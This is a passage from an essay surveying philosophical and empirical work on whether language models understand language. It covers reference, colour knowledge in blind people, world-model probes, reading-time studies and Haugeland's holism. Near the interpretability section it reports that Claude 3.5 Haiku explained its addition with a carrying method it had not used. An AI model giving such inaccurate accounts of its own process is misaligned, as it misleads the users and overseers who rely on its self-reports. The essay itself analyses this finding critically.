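3. A language model receives W and learns P from text, but it learns neither K nor L.
4. A second community might live in a completely different world and share none of these concepts. Its set K′ could also have N members, and its probabilities P′ could be almost equal to P. Words are arbitrary, so it could even use the same ones.
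5. The two communities would then produce the same text. A model trained on that text could not tell whether a word stood for a concept in K or one in K′.
6. The model's words are therefore detached from any meaning.

Nissani defends the crucial fourth step by arguing that whatever exists is possible, so since one community has these probabilities, another could have them too. But this only shows that the probabilities are possible for people with our concepts, not for people with entirely different ones, and Nissani says that the probabilities result partly from what the concepts mean and how they are related. In English text, ice melts, cools drinks and makes roads slippery. The other world would need something related in all the same ways to its own versions of drinks and roads, and so on for every word in the language. It is not obvious that its concepts would then be completely different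 from ours.

A weaker version of the premise is true. If our world had an exact mirror image, its inhabitants would write the same books as we do, and nobody could tell from the books alone which hand we call right. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out more generally in 1928 that a pattern of relations fits any collection with enough members if we can choose the relations freely. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a matching pattern is not enough to make words refer to particular things.

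Even so, the conclusion does not follow from the ambiguity. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. In 1750 nobody on Earth could have told the two liquids apart, yet the English word "water" already referred to the one on Earth, because that was what English speakers had been drinking and talking about. Likewise, a model's training text came from our world, whether or not the model could tell it from text written elsewhere.

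The argument would also imply that people's thoughts have no meaning, since two different worlds could in principle send the same signals along a person's nerves. Nissani exempts people because they learn concepts along with words, but this assumes that the senses settle what those concepts are about. The proof therefore fails to show that models cannot understand, although it is right that the pattern of a text does not by itself connect the text to the world.

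### Meaning from other words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. "Justice" does not refer to an object, and "perpetual motion machine" refers to nothing that exists, but both mean something. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" does not depend on how stamps look. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, and intelligent ants might use a scent as a stamp. Roughly, something is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

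On this account, known as conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mostly in its relations to other words, such as "payment", "letter" and "delivery". A model can learn many of these relations from text, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, which matters for some words and not for others. The octopus could not pick out a coconut on a beach, so it lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", much as people lacked part of the meaning of "water" before they knew its chemical composition.

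The theory explains well how a text-trained model could know a great deal about stamps, but it has more trouble explaining why the model's network of concepts is about our world and not another with the same pattern. In a 2022 study described by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names with the numerical codes computers use to display those colours. GPT-3 could then produce good codes for other colour names. It had apparently learned from text how colours are related, but it still needed a few examples to connect its colour words to the codes.

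### Referring with other people's help

People can also refer to things that only others have encountered. In a 2024 argument summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen say that we can talk about the mathematician Peano without having met him because we belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. They suggest that a model trained on that community's writing might inherit the name's reference in much the same way.

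Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that a community's usage does not settle what a particular sentence means. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge that she said something false, even if her listeners thought she meant the cricket bat, so what she said depends on what she intended. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have no such intentions, so nothing determines what the models' sentences say.

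But a model that mentions a bat in the window and then recommends calling a wildlife rescuer has presumably used the animal meaning of "bat". Piantadosi and Hill count the internal state behind that use as a kind of intention, because it causes the model to write what it does. So the disagreement is partly about what an intention is, and examples like Sita's do not settle that.

Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that a model's internal state can refer to something if it carries information about that thing and training favoured it for carrying that information. Text-trained models can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote the text deal with the world. Most people know about enriched uranium in a similarly indirect way. Models can meet the second condition through post-training, in which people reward accurate answers. These rewards set a standard the model can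 fail to meet, which matters because a state that could never be wrong would not represent anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some of these models' states are about the world, but not that the models understand language.

They also argue that senses are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. If implants recorded everything millions of people saw, heard and did, and developers trained a network to predict the recordings, the network would connect words with sights, sounds and movements far more richly than a language model does. But it would have only other people's recordings, just as a language model has only other people's text.

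*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, challenges the second condition by arguing that fine-tuning directs a model's states towards human beliefs rather than the world. If every worker wrongly believed that the Great Wall of China was visible from the Moon, training would favour the false answer. This is a good objection to relying on workers' approval, but it has less force when developers reward a model for writing a program that runs correctly, because the reward then depends on what the program does. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but maintains that the problem is unsolved.

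### What blind people know about colour

Whether words alone can teach someone about a sensation is partly an empirical question. The English philosopher John Locke wrote in 1690 of a studious blind man who decided scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought someone without sight might learn facts about colours but could not have the idea of one. Marina Bedny and her colleagues at Johns Hopkins University have tested how much people blind from birth understand about colour.

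In a study published in 2019, 20 blind adults and two groups of sighted adults compared animals by size, height, shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so blind people should have known it best if they had learned mainly by remembering descriptions. Their mistakes suggested that they instead worked out an animal's appearance from its type and habitat, for instance by reasoning that a bat has a mammal's skin and a bird's shape.

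In a second study, published in 2021, blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups thought that two bananas were more likely to be the same colour than two cars were, and they thought the same of two stop signs, whose colour has a purpose. They also reasoned in similar ways about invented objects and gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. From hearing people talk, the blind participants had evidently learned more about how colour works than about which things are which colour.

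These results count against the view that people need to see colours to understand how they work. They do not show that text alone would be enough, because the blind participants had bodies and other senses. Someone who has felt the difference between a ripe and an unripe banana has a basis for understanding that bananas might also change colour as they ripen. In Harnad's terms, the participants already had many words connected to the world and could use them to learn others.

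### Passing as someone with a missing sense

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, tested what people can learn from talk with a version of Turing's test that he calls the imitation game. A judge who has a particular ability sends typed questions to two hidden people. One has the ability and the other pretends to, and the judge has to decide which is which. In experiments that Collins and three colleagues published in 2006, colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally, and people without perfect pitch pretended they could name a musical note without hearing another for comparison.

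The judges generally could not pick out colour-blind people pretending to have normal colour vision, but they usually caught people pretending to have perfect pitch. Both groups lacked the sensation or ability they were describing, so that lack alone cannot explain the difference. Collins's explanation is that colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colours. Few people have perfect pitch, so those who lack it have rarely heard anyone discuss it. When people with normal colour vision pretended to be colour-blind, colour-blind judges usually caught them too. These pretenders could see everything a colour-blind person sees and more, but had little experience of how colour-blind people talk.

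Collins calls this fluency interactional expertise, the ability to talk like an expert in a practice without being able to do it. He believes people acquire it through long conversation with those who can. After spending decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, he answered questions about their field in another test. Nine researchers compared his answers with a physicist's. Seven could not tell who was who, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

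The comparison between colour and pitch is imperfect because most colour-blind people see colours and confuse only some of them, such as certain reds and greens, so they had less to fake than the people who could not name notes. The games were also small. Collins credits conversation, in which other people react to mistakes, so his results do not directly show what reading alone would achieve. They do show that someone can discuss a perceptual ability convincingly without having it, and that having more sensations does not guarantee the right words. By contrast, the deaf adults in Nicaragua who grew up without a conventional language had ordinary sight but little access to talk about what others believed.

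### Which parts of a concept text-trained models recover

Psychologists have asked large numbers of people to rate words on features such as how pleasant they are or how strongly people experience them through smell. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, gave the same task to four models for about 4,400 words. Seven of the features, such as pleasantness and excitement, were not directly about the senses or movement. Six were about the senses, and five were about actions with a part of the body, such as the hand or foot.

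The researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of features for which they found no clear evidence that the model agreed less.

| | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven other features | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Six sensory features | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
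| Five movement features | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The two models trained only on text therefore matched people on some general features but on none that concerned the senses or the body. GPT-3.5's ratings of pleasantness correlated at 0.90 with the human averages, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports correlations for GPT-3.5 of only 0.27 for how strongly people experience something by sight and 0.38 for actions with the foot or leg.

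GPT-4, whose training included images, reached 0.76 for sight and 0.58 for the foot or leg. If images caused the improvement, the features most closely related to sight should have improved most, and they did. How closely a feature was related to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini. But GPT-4 probably differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Gemini was also trained on images and did not match people on any of the sensory features, so images alone were evidently not enough.

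In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) raise the possibility that text contains more information about the senses than it seems to, which would make text and the senses hard to separate as sources. Xu and colleagues suggest that movement was hardest for the models either because people seldom describe their movements in detail or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body. Better text should help only if the first explanation is right.

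### More ratings, more pictures and robots

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested the effect of better text by training GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of how strongly people experience words through the senses and movement. This raised the correlation between how the model's ratings and people's ratings grouped English words from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58, so the model had not just memorised a list.

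The training gave the model no new senses, so much of its earlier shortfall must have come from a lack of information or practice. Before the training, it also did badly on sight, although it can process images. But training on similar material in a question-and-answer format helped much less, so some of the improvement may have come from learning how people use the rating scale rather than from a better grasp of what the scale measures.

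Newer models still differ from people in the associations they produce without suggestions. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list properties or situations they associated with abstract words such as "justice", as people had done in earlier studies. The models gave more verbal associations than people and mentioned feelings less often. The researchers then compared the types of property that models and people gave for each word. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. The estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97.

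This ceiling somewhat exaggerates the gap because it compares averages over many people, and one person's answers would match the average less well. The gap is still large, and a second experiment with other words found nearly the same gap. But when the models rated words directly on features such as emotion and touch, the best model reached 0.76, compared with a human ceiling of about 0.87. These models seem to have had knowledge that they did not use unless asked, like the models that could explain a car wash but recommended walking to it.

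Larger models produced better ratings but not better lists, and image input did not close the gap between the models' lists and people's either. Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that more text alone may not be enough. However, models that had only been pretrained were moderately closer to people, so part of the gap probably comes from training models to be assistants. An assistant trained to give tidy definitions might include less about feelings for that reason, regardless of what it has learned about them.

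Robots provide a better test of the idea that concepts need a body. In a blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe recent systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that are trained on images and language together with records of the robot's position and movements. This training favours internal states that help the robot act successfully, which fits the two conditions for reference more directly than learning from text does. A language model that only sends commands to a separate robot controller would not gain such states. No published study seems to have checked whether training on movement brings a model's ratings of movement words closer to people's. Such a study could help decide between Xu and colleagues' two explanations.

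### What Mary had not seen

In 1982 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought she would learn something new, what it is like to see red, and concluded that the physical facts leave something out. He later rejected that conclusion. Other philosophers, including David Lewis, hold that Mary gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red, but learns no new fact.

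Knowing about a sensation is different from having had it. The blind adults knew a lot about colour, and the colour-blind people who pretended to have normal colour vision knew how people talk about it. The rating studies measure this sort of knowledge too. When Xu and colleagues used the original instructions for some of the features, the models responded that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. Mary could have answered that question about colour before she had seen any.

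Some disputes about machines do depend on having had the sensation, such as whether a model that has never felt a tickle can fully understand the word. Mitchell told the Santa Fe Institute in 2023 that language models appear to understand "but do not have experiences". Engineers can change this if "experiences" means interaction with the world, but adding a camera might not help if it means feeling.

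Most of the other disputes do not depend on knowing what colours look like. A hearer who knows which car is John's can work out from a blue car that he has arrived, without knowing what blue looks like. Mary could refer to red things from inside her room and predict which colours would clash on a poster. She might have trouble picking out a red card from a pile the first time she saw one, just as the octopus could not find a coconut. But that is a problem of recognition, and a trained camera system can sort cards by colour whether or not it sees red as people do.

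## Whether similar answers come from similar processes

A language model might conclude from the blue car that John has arrived, but by a process quite unlike a person's. Human and machine understanding would then differ in kind, in the sense that their mechanisms differ, but the model might still understand the reply just as well. Some researchers infer a model's process from its mistakes, or compare its predictions with people's eye movements and brain activity. Others examine the model's internal workings and change them.

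### Directions through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models only on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and the turns between them, such as "north" or "south-west". The models learned to predict the next turn without being given a map. One model, trained on 91 million random routes, produced valid directions 99% of the time.

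Valid directions are weaker evidence of a map than they seem. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. Someone who knew nothing about the board and chose columns at random would still make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore set a stricter test. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. The model trained on random routes scored only 0.50 out of 1 on this test, although it could almost always tell different intersections apart. They also drew the map that the model's routes implied, adding a false street only when a route was impossible without one. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Random errors alone do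 not seem to explain this, because correct routes with random errors added at the same rate implied a map much closer to the real one.

Detours also led the model to produce invalid routes. When the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, only 51% of its routes were valid. Models trained on the shortest routes were more fragile. Replacing 1% of turns at random cut one such model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%.

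Vafa and colleagues inferred from the models' directions that the models were very far from having recovered the street map. But a driver with a perfect map who keeps losing their place would also give strange directions.

### Defining a rhyme and failing to write one

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, report a similar mismatch in general-purpose models. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. But when asked to fill a gap in a poem of that form, it chose a word that did not rhyme. Asked about the result, it correctly said that the lines did not rhyme. The researchers named this pattern after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

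They use it to question what a test designed for people can show about a machine. An examiner can test a student with a few questions because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake in every poem. More formally, let f(x) be a person's or a model's verdict on whether example x fits a concept, and let f* be the correct set of verdicts. Let F be the set of interpretations that people actually adopt. A set of questions S is a good test for people, or a "keystone", if

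f ∈ F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S together imply f = f*.

A model's interpretation may lie outside F, in which case it could agree with f* on every question in S and still be wrong about other examples. This reasoning is sound, but Mancoridis and colleagues go too far when they write that such tests are valid only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. A test would also work if models misunderstood concepts in different ways, provided that its questions detected every such misunderstanding.

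To find out whether models pass tests on concepts they misunderstand, the researchers evaluated seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they defined correctly, their error rates were 0.40 for writing new examples, 0.40 for editing existing ones and 0.55 for judging whether an example fitted. The last rate means that about 28% of the judgements were wrong, because guessing, which is wrong half the time, scores 1 on this scale.

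The LessWrong post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they do not understand, and that nobody gave people the same tasks. It halves all three failure rates, to 28%, 20% and 20%, to undo the paper's scaling. This is right for the judgements, but the paper describes such scaling only for tasks where a guess has an even chance of being right, which is not true of writing a sonnet. The post still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly, and doubts that people would fail 20 to 30% of the time.

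Mancoridis and colleagues partly answered the point about memorised definitions. They simulated a harder test, which a model passed only if it also judged several examples correctly. Passing this test predicted the model's performance on further examples only slightly better than passing the original test did.

The study also tested whether models were self-consistent by asking each one to produce an example of a concept and later asking it whether the example fit. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 0.04. Yet R1 misapplied concepts about as often as the others, so its mistakes may reflect a stable misunderstanding. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. The study gives good reason not to treat a model's correct definition as proof of understanding, but without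 a human comparison, it does not show that people never define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

### Why readers go back

Two procedures can give the same answers but slow down at different points, so psychologists use timing to tell them apart. Reading is convenient for comparing language models with people because both go through a text word by word. In the sentence "Because the suspect changed the file deserves further investigation after the murder trial," most readers take the file to be what the suspect changed, then realize at "deserves" that they were wrong. A comma after "changed" prevents the mistake.

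According to surprisal theory, the difficulty of "deserves" depends only on how unexpected it is. A word's surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is its probability given the words before it, so a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of three bits. If the theory is right, predicting the next word is enough to explain where readers struggle. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, using 368 readers and 409 sets of surprisal estimates from language models. They calculated how much reading time each bit adds in ordinary sentences, then used the result to predict the extra difficulty of misleading sentences.

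| Extra difficulty in misleading sentences | Readers | Closest model-based prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the key word, when readers then moved on | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Frequency of looking back from the key word | 92% higher | 8% higher |
| Frequency of looking back from the next word | 102% higher | 21% higher |
| Time before getting past the next word, when readers looked back | 584 ms | 29 ms |

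Surprisal therefore predicts the small delay when people keep reading without looking back, but hardly any of the rereading. No plausible adjustment makes the predicted delay long enough. Even if the key word had 25 bits of surprisal in the misleading sentence and none in the clear one, the most generous estimate of 12.4 milliseconds per bit would add only 310 milliseconds. Equally surprising words also had different effects in different sentences. After words of 12 to 15 bits, readers who looked back took about 800 milliseconds to get past the next word in ordinary sentences and about 1,840 milliseconds in misleading ones.

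Timkey and colleagues suggest that readers sometimes fail to fit a word into the sentence structure they have built and have to repair that structure. In *Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms*, Paape, Linzen and Vasishth (2026) measure reading in four ways and also find that surprisal does not fully explain their reading data, though the two studies share an author.

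Models with more weights and more training text predicted smaller effects, which were further from those measured in readers. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) finds that larger models also fit reading times for ordinary texts less well than smaller ones do, and rules out the explanation that they had seen those texts in training. This counts against the strict experience claim, since models seem to move further from the human process as they gain experience of text and get better at prediction.

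*What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*, the US National Science Foundation's account of the eye-movement study, describes the temptation to infer a human-like mechanism from human-like language. It would be just as hasty to conclude that models do not understand misleading sentences, because the study measured how well models predict words and did not test how they interpreted the sentences. Its models were also old or small, with at most 12 billion weights.

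People may also reread because they forget. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) cites the argument that models, unlike people, have perfect access to a large amount of preceding text. This difference in memory may also explain another result the paper describes. When people rate how natural a sentence sounds, reading an unrelated text first pulls their ratings towards the middle of the scale, but seeing a picture first has almost no such effect. Models' ratings shift after pictures too, apparently because models keep the picture in their context while people set it aside.

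In Adler's terms, a difference in memory is a difference of degree. Someone who remembered every word exactly would presumably reread less, but few people would say that person understood language differently.

### Who did what to whom

Swapping the two people in "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" changes the meaning but not the words. In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) scanned the brains of 30 people as they read 108 sentences, including many with such swaps. For every pair of sentences, the researchers calculated how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar a computer model's representations of the two sentences were. They then correlated the two sets of similarities.

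On the pairs that shared most of their words, five transformers, the type of network behind current language models, had an average correlation of −0.05 with the brain data. A method that ignored word order scored −0.20, and a hybrid that explicitly recorded who did what to whom scored 0.07. So the brain seems to distinguish these roles more sharply than the transformers' overall representations do. One reviewer of *When word order matters* publicly called this a bold challenge to earlier claims that models resemble human cognition because their representations correlate with brain activity.

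The challenge to those claims is convincing, partly because some earlier studies had found high correlations even for untrained networks. But the result is weak evidence about understanding. A correlation of 0.07 is tiny, and people's ratings of how similar the sentences were in meaning had almost no correlation with the brain data either, so a poor match with brain scans can't show that a model fails to grasp meaning.

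The study also contains evidence that models do register the roles. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the same pairs, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.84, the highest of any method. The hybrid used GPT-4 to identify who did what.

*Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how both results can be true. In four models, the overall similarity of two sentences did not reflect whether the same person was acting in both. But some attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between words, reliably tracked who acted on whom, information that an overall comparison tends to miss.

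### The board inside an Othello model

Othello is a board game in which players place discs on a grid and turn over the discs they trap. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to work out from the Othello network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was usually right. Its accuracy alone does not show that the Othello network used an internal board, because the list of moves already determines where the discs are, and a powerful probe might do the calculation itself. The board might also be a by-product that plays no part in choosing moves.

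Li's group therefore changed the network's internal activity so that the probe would detect a disc of the other colour on one square. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. This shows that the network's later behaviour depends on the represented information, whereas reading it out shows only that it is there.

When Vafa and colleagues applied their stricter tests to two of these networks, the results depended on the training games. The network trained on computer-generated games treated different openings alike when they led to the same board, and it almost always continued to play legally after the researchers replaced its moves. The network trained on championship games failed both tests. Champions avoid most of the legal moves, so their games contain less information about the rules.

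### A good map and a lost driver

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, September 2026) applied the same approach to the Manhattan model that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random routes. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity at each intersection and subtracted the overall average to get a characteristic pattern for each one. From these patterns they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. The model also represented the streets. For 77% of them, when the researchers inserted the pattern for one intersection and then gave the model a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew the most.

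To check that the model used these patterns, they "teleported" the taxi. They chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the destination but in different directions. With the taxi at X, they changed the model's internal state h to

h + 1.5u(T) − 1.5u(X)

where u is the pattern for each place. If the model used the patterns to locate the taxi, it should now give the turn that leads from T to the destination. It did so in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections and none when they changed nothing. By contrast, they could also read each intersection's latitude and longitude from the patterns, but they did not show that the model uses those coordinates.

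The model also tracked the direction of its destination. Removing this information left its turns legal but made it much worse at reaching distant places.

The strange directions came mostly from the model losing track of its position. It stores about 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns, and the pattern for the true position weakens on long journeys far from the destination, which were rare in training. The pattern for another intersection can then become stronger and lead the model to give a turn that does not exist. Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. When the researchers kept strengthening the pattern for the correct position, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63% to 72%.

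The incoherent map was therefore mostly an artefact of using the model's directions to infer what was inside it. But Vafa and colleagues' verdict still seems right for the models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, in which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of the intersections.

The comparison supports the experience claim, because models of much the same design learned a good or poor map depending on the routes they had seen. But there were also more of the random routes, so variety may not be the only cause. The training task also matters. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a model that also had to predict its own next internal state produced routes that implied a more accurate map.

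These networks are tiny and trained on closed domains, but similar methods work on full language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model had activated "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before starting the line. When the researchers suppressed that word, the line ended in "habit" instead.

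The same work found that the model's method of addition clearly differs from the way people learn to add. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the total along one pathway while working out the last digit along another. It got the right answer, but when asked how, its explanation was the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which it had not used. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence of its process.

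### Proofs that nobody had written

According to Lappin, one camp in the debate dismisses language models as "stochastic parrots" that only reproduce their training data. Open problems in mathematics are a strong test of that view, because their answers cannot already be in the data.

In November 2026, OpenAI released a proof by one of its models about matrix multiplication, a basic operation on grids of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n grids in the usual way takes about n³ steps. Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. The model proved that it is exactly 2.25. Outside researchers have since re-proved the faster method behind this result, and the paper formalises the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs.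 Sophie Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that OpenAI's models also settled two of the main open problems in optimisation.

If "recombining text" means repeating likely passages with small changes, these results refute the claim, because a system that echoed expert opinion would have favoured 2. If it means putting known ideas together in new ways, the claim may be true, but it also describes most human proofs and so does not distinguish machines from mathematicians. Lappin argued in June 2026 that models' falling scores on unfamiliar inference problems suggest pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning. That may be right for those tests, but it is now hard to defend as a general account.

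The proofs provide little evidence that models think as mathematicians do, since a proof is valid whatever method produced it. They are also poor evidence of whether models grasp tacit meaning. A program can check a fully formal proof because every step is explicit, but no program can certify that a blue car in the driveway means that John is home.

### Which differences matter

Putnam argued in 1967 that pain cannot simply be a state of the human brain, because an octopus can presumably feel pain and its nervous system is very different. Philosophers call this idea multiple realisability: different materials can give rise to the same mental state. It supports functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it does. On this view, A understands the reply about the car if the reply puts A in a state that draws on what A knows about John's car and leads A to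 expect John. That state should also lead A to stop expecting John on hearing that the car is a neighbour's. A machine in such a state would understand the reply too.

Systems made of different materials can use the same procedure, just as two computers with different chips can run the same program. The British neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description for such a system: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. The eye-movement study and the work on addition suggest that people and models differ at the level of procedure. A functionalist has to decide how much of the procedure is part of understanding.

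Whether a machine understands must depend at least partly on how it produces its answers. In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length. It would talk like a person, but only by looking up each reply, and Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. Functionalists can agree, because the machine lacks the inner states that normally lead from a question to an answer.

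Requiring a system to follow the whole human procedure would be too strict. People who add on their fingers and people who add in columns both understand addition, and a reader who never needs to look back doesn't understand less because of it. A functionalist can reasonably say that a difference in process matters if it changes what the system would do in other relevant cases. The Manhattan models with good and poor maps gave equally valid directions on ordinary routes, but they performed differently when detours were needed. By the same standard, a habit of weighing the distance to a car wash against the need to bring the car is a defect if it leads to the wrong choice.

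Some philosophers think this makes multiple realisability look easier than it is. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that its defenders describe mental states loosely and brain states in fine detail. The defenders therefore count people and octopuses as sharing pain but having different brain states. If their pain were described as precisely as their brains, they might not share a mental state. Similarly, a person and a model may both "understand the reply" only when understanding is described loosely. A fuller description might include the person's memories of John or pleasure that he has come.

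Others reject functionalism. If Searle was right that following a procedure is never enough for understanding, a program that copied the process of human reading exactly would still not understand what it read. Finding an accurate map inside a model would also not be evidence that the model understands.

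## Whether understanding requires taking part in a shared life

Searle thought that programs lack certain causal powers of the brain. Other philosophers object instead that nothing matters to machines and that nobody can hold them to what they say. If these philosophers are right, more text, a camera or a better internal map would not give a machine understanding. The difference between people and machines would be one of status, or of the sort of being a machine is.

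### Wet raincoats and a frightened rat

The American philosopher John Haugeland argued for this view in his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language". He held that nobody can understand a text by adding up the meanings of its words, because each part makes sense only within a larger whole. He called this "holism" and distinguished four kinds.

Holism of intentional interpretation is the idea that we make sense of behaviour in light of its context. A chess move, for example, makes sense only in the position that earlier moves produced. As Lemelin (2025) explains in *Haugeland's understanding*, someone who claims that an unfamiliar device plays chess needs a consistent way to identify its inputs and outputs and translate them into moves. A sceptic can then test the claim by playing against the device. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on the essay, applies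 the idea to people. Someone who lies down in the road may be tired or protesting against lorries, and which explanation is more plausible depends on what else we think they believe.

Common-sense holism means that any piece of everyday knowledge may matter. In the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", "it" could grammatically refer to the raincoat or the bathtub. Readers choose the raincoat because they know that people put dripping clothes in bathtubs.

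Situation holism concerns a whole episode. In one of Haugeland's stories, a man called Khoja sees the moon down a well and tries to fish it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock, then comes loose, and Khoja falls on his back, sees the moon in the sky, and is proud of having put it back. Haugeland never mentions a reflection, so the reader has to work out Khoja's mistake and keep it in mind to the end.

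Haugeland's fourth kind, existential holism, depends on the reader having a self, which is why he complained that "computers don't give a damn". In his example, a dog frightened a friend's pet rat, which ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled the rat out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", which suggest being simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thought a translator could choose correctly only by appreciating that the incident was embarrassing, and that only a being with a self that can be "awkwardly compromised" can experience embarrassment.

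### How current models do on Haugeland's examples

Lemelin thinks today's models appear to meet every condition except the existential one. They reply sensibly in conversation, resolve ambiguities and follow stories. When asked about the raincoat, ChatGPT answered that the coat, not the bathtub, was wet, since a wet bathtub would be no reason to leave a coat there. Even long-time doubters of machines' common sense, such as Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, concede that models have overcome the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test built from ambiguous pronouns. But the raincoat sentence has been in print since 1979, so ChatGPT may have been trained on it. The car wash errors also show that models' common sense is still uneven.

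The rat story is harder to classify. Haugeland presented it as a test of performance, in which the translator has to pick the right German word. The choice depends on the fact that people who undress in public are usually embarrassed, and novels and memoirs contain plenty of information about embarrassment. A model could therefore choose correctly without a self, much as blind people can explain why bananas change colour. If so, the example doesn't show what Haugeland intended.

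Lemelin defends Haugeland by distinguishing two views of what caring contributes. On an additive view, a person and a machine share the ability to interpret a text, and the person also has a sense of self. On a transformative view, caring changes the ability itself, so the person and the machine have different abilities even if they produce the same translation. Lemelin adapts this distinction from Matthew Boyle, who argues that reason changes human perception throughout instead of adding something to the perception animals have.

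A bored translator can work on the rat story without caring about the rat or its owner. The transformative view allows this, because it requires only that something matters to the translator, not that this story does. But the view then needs a reason to think that caring changes what a reader understands, and not just how they feel about it or what they do next.

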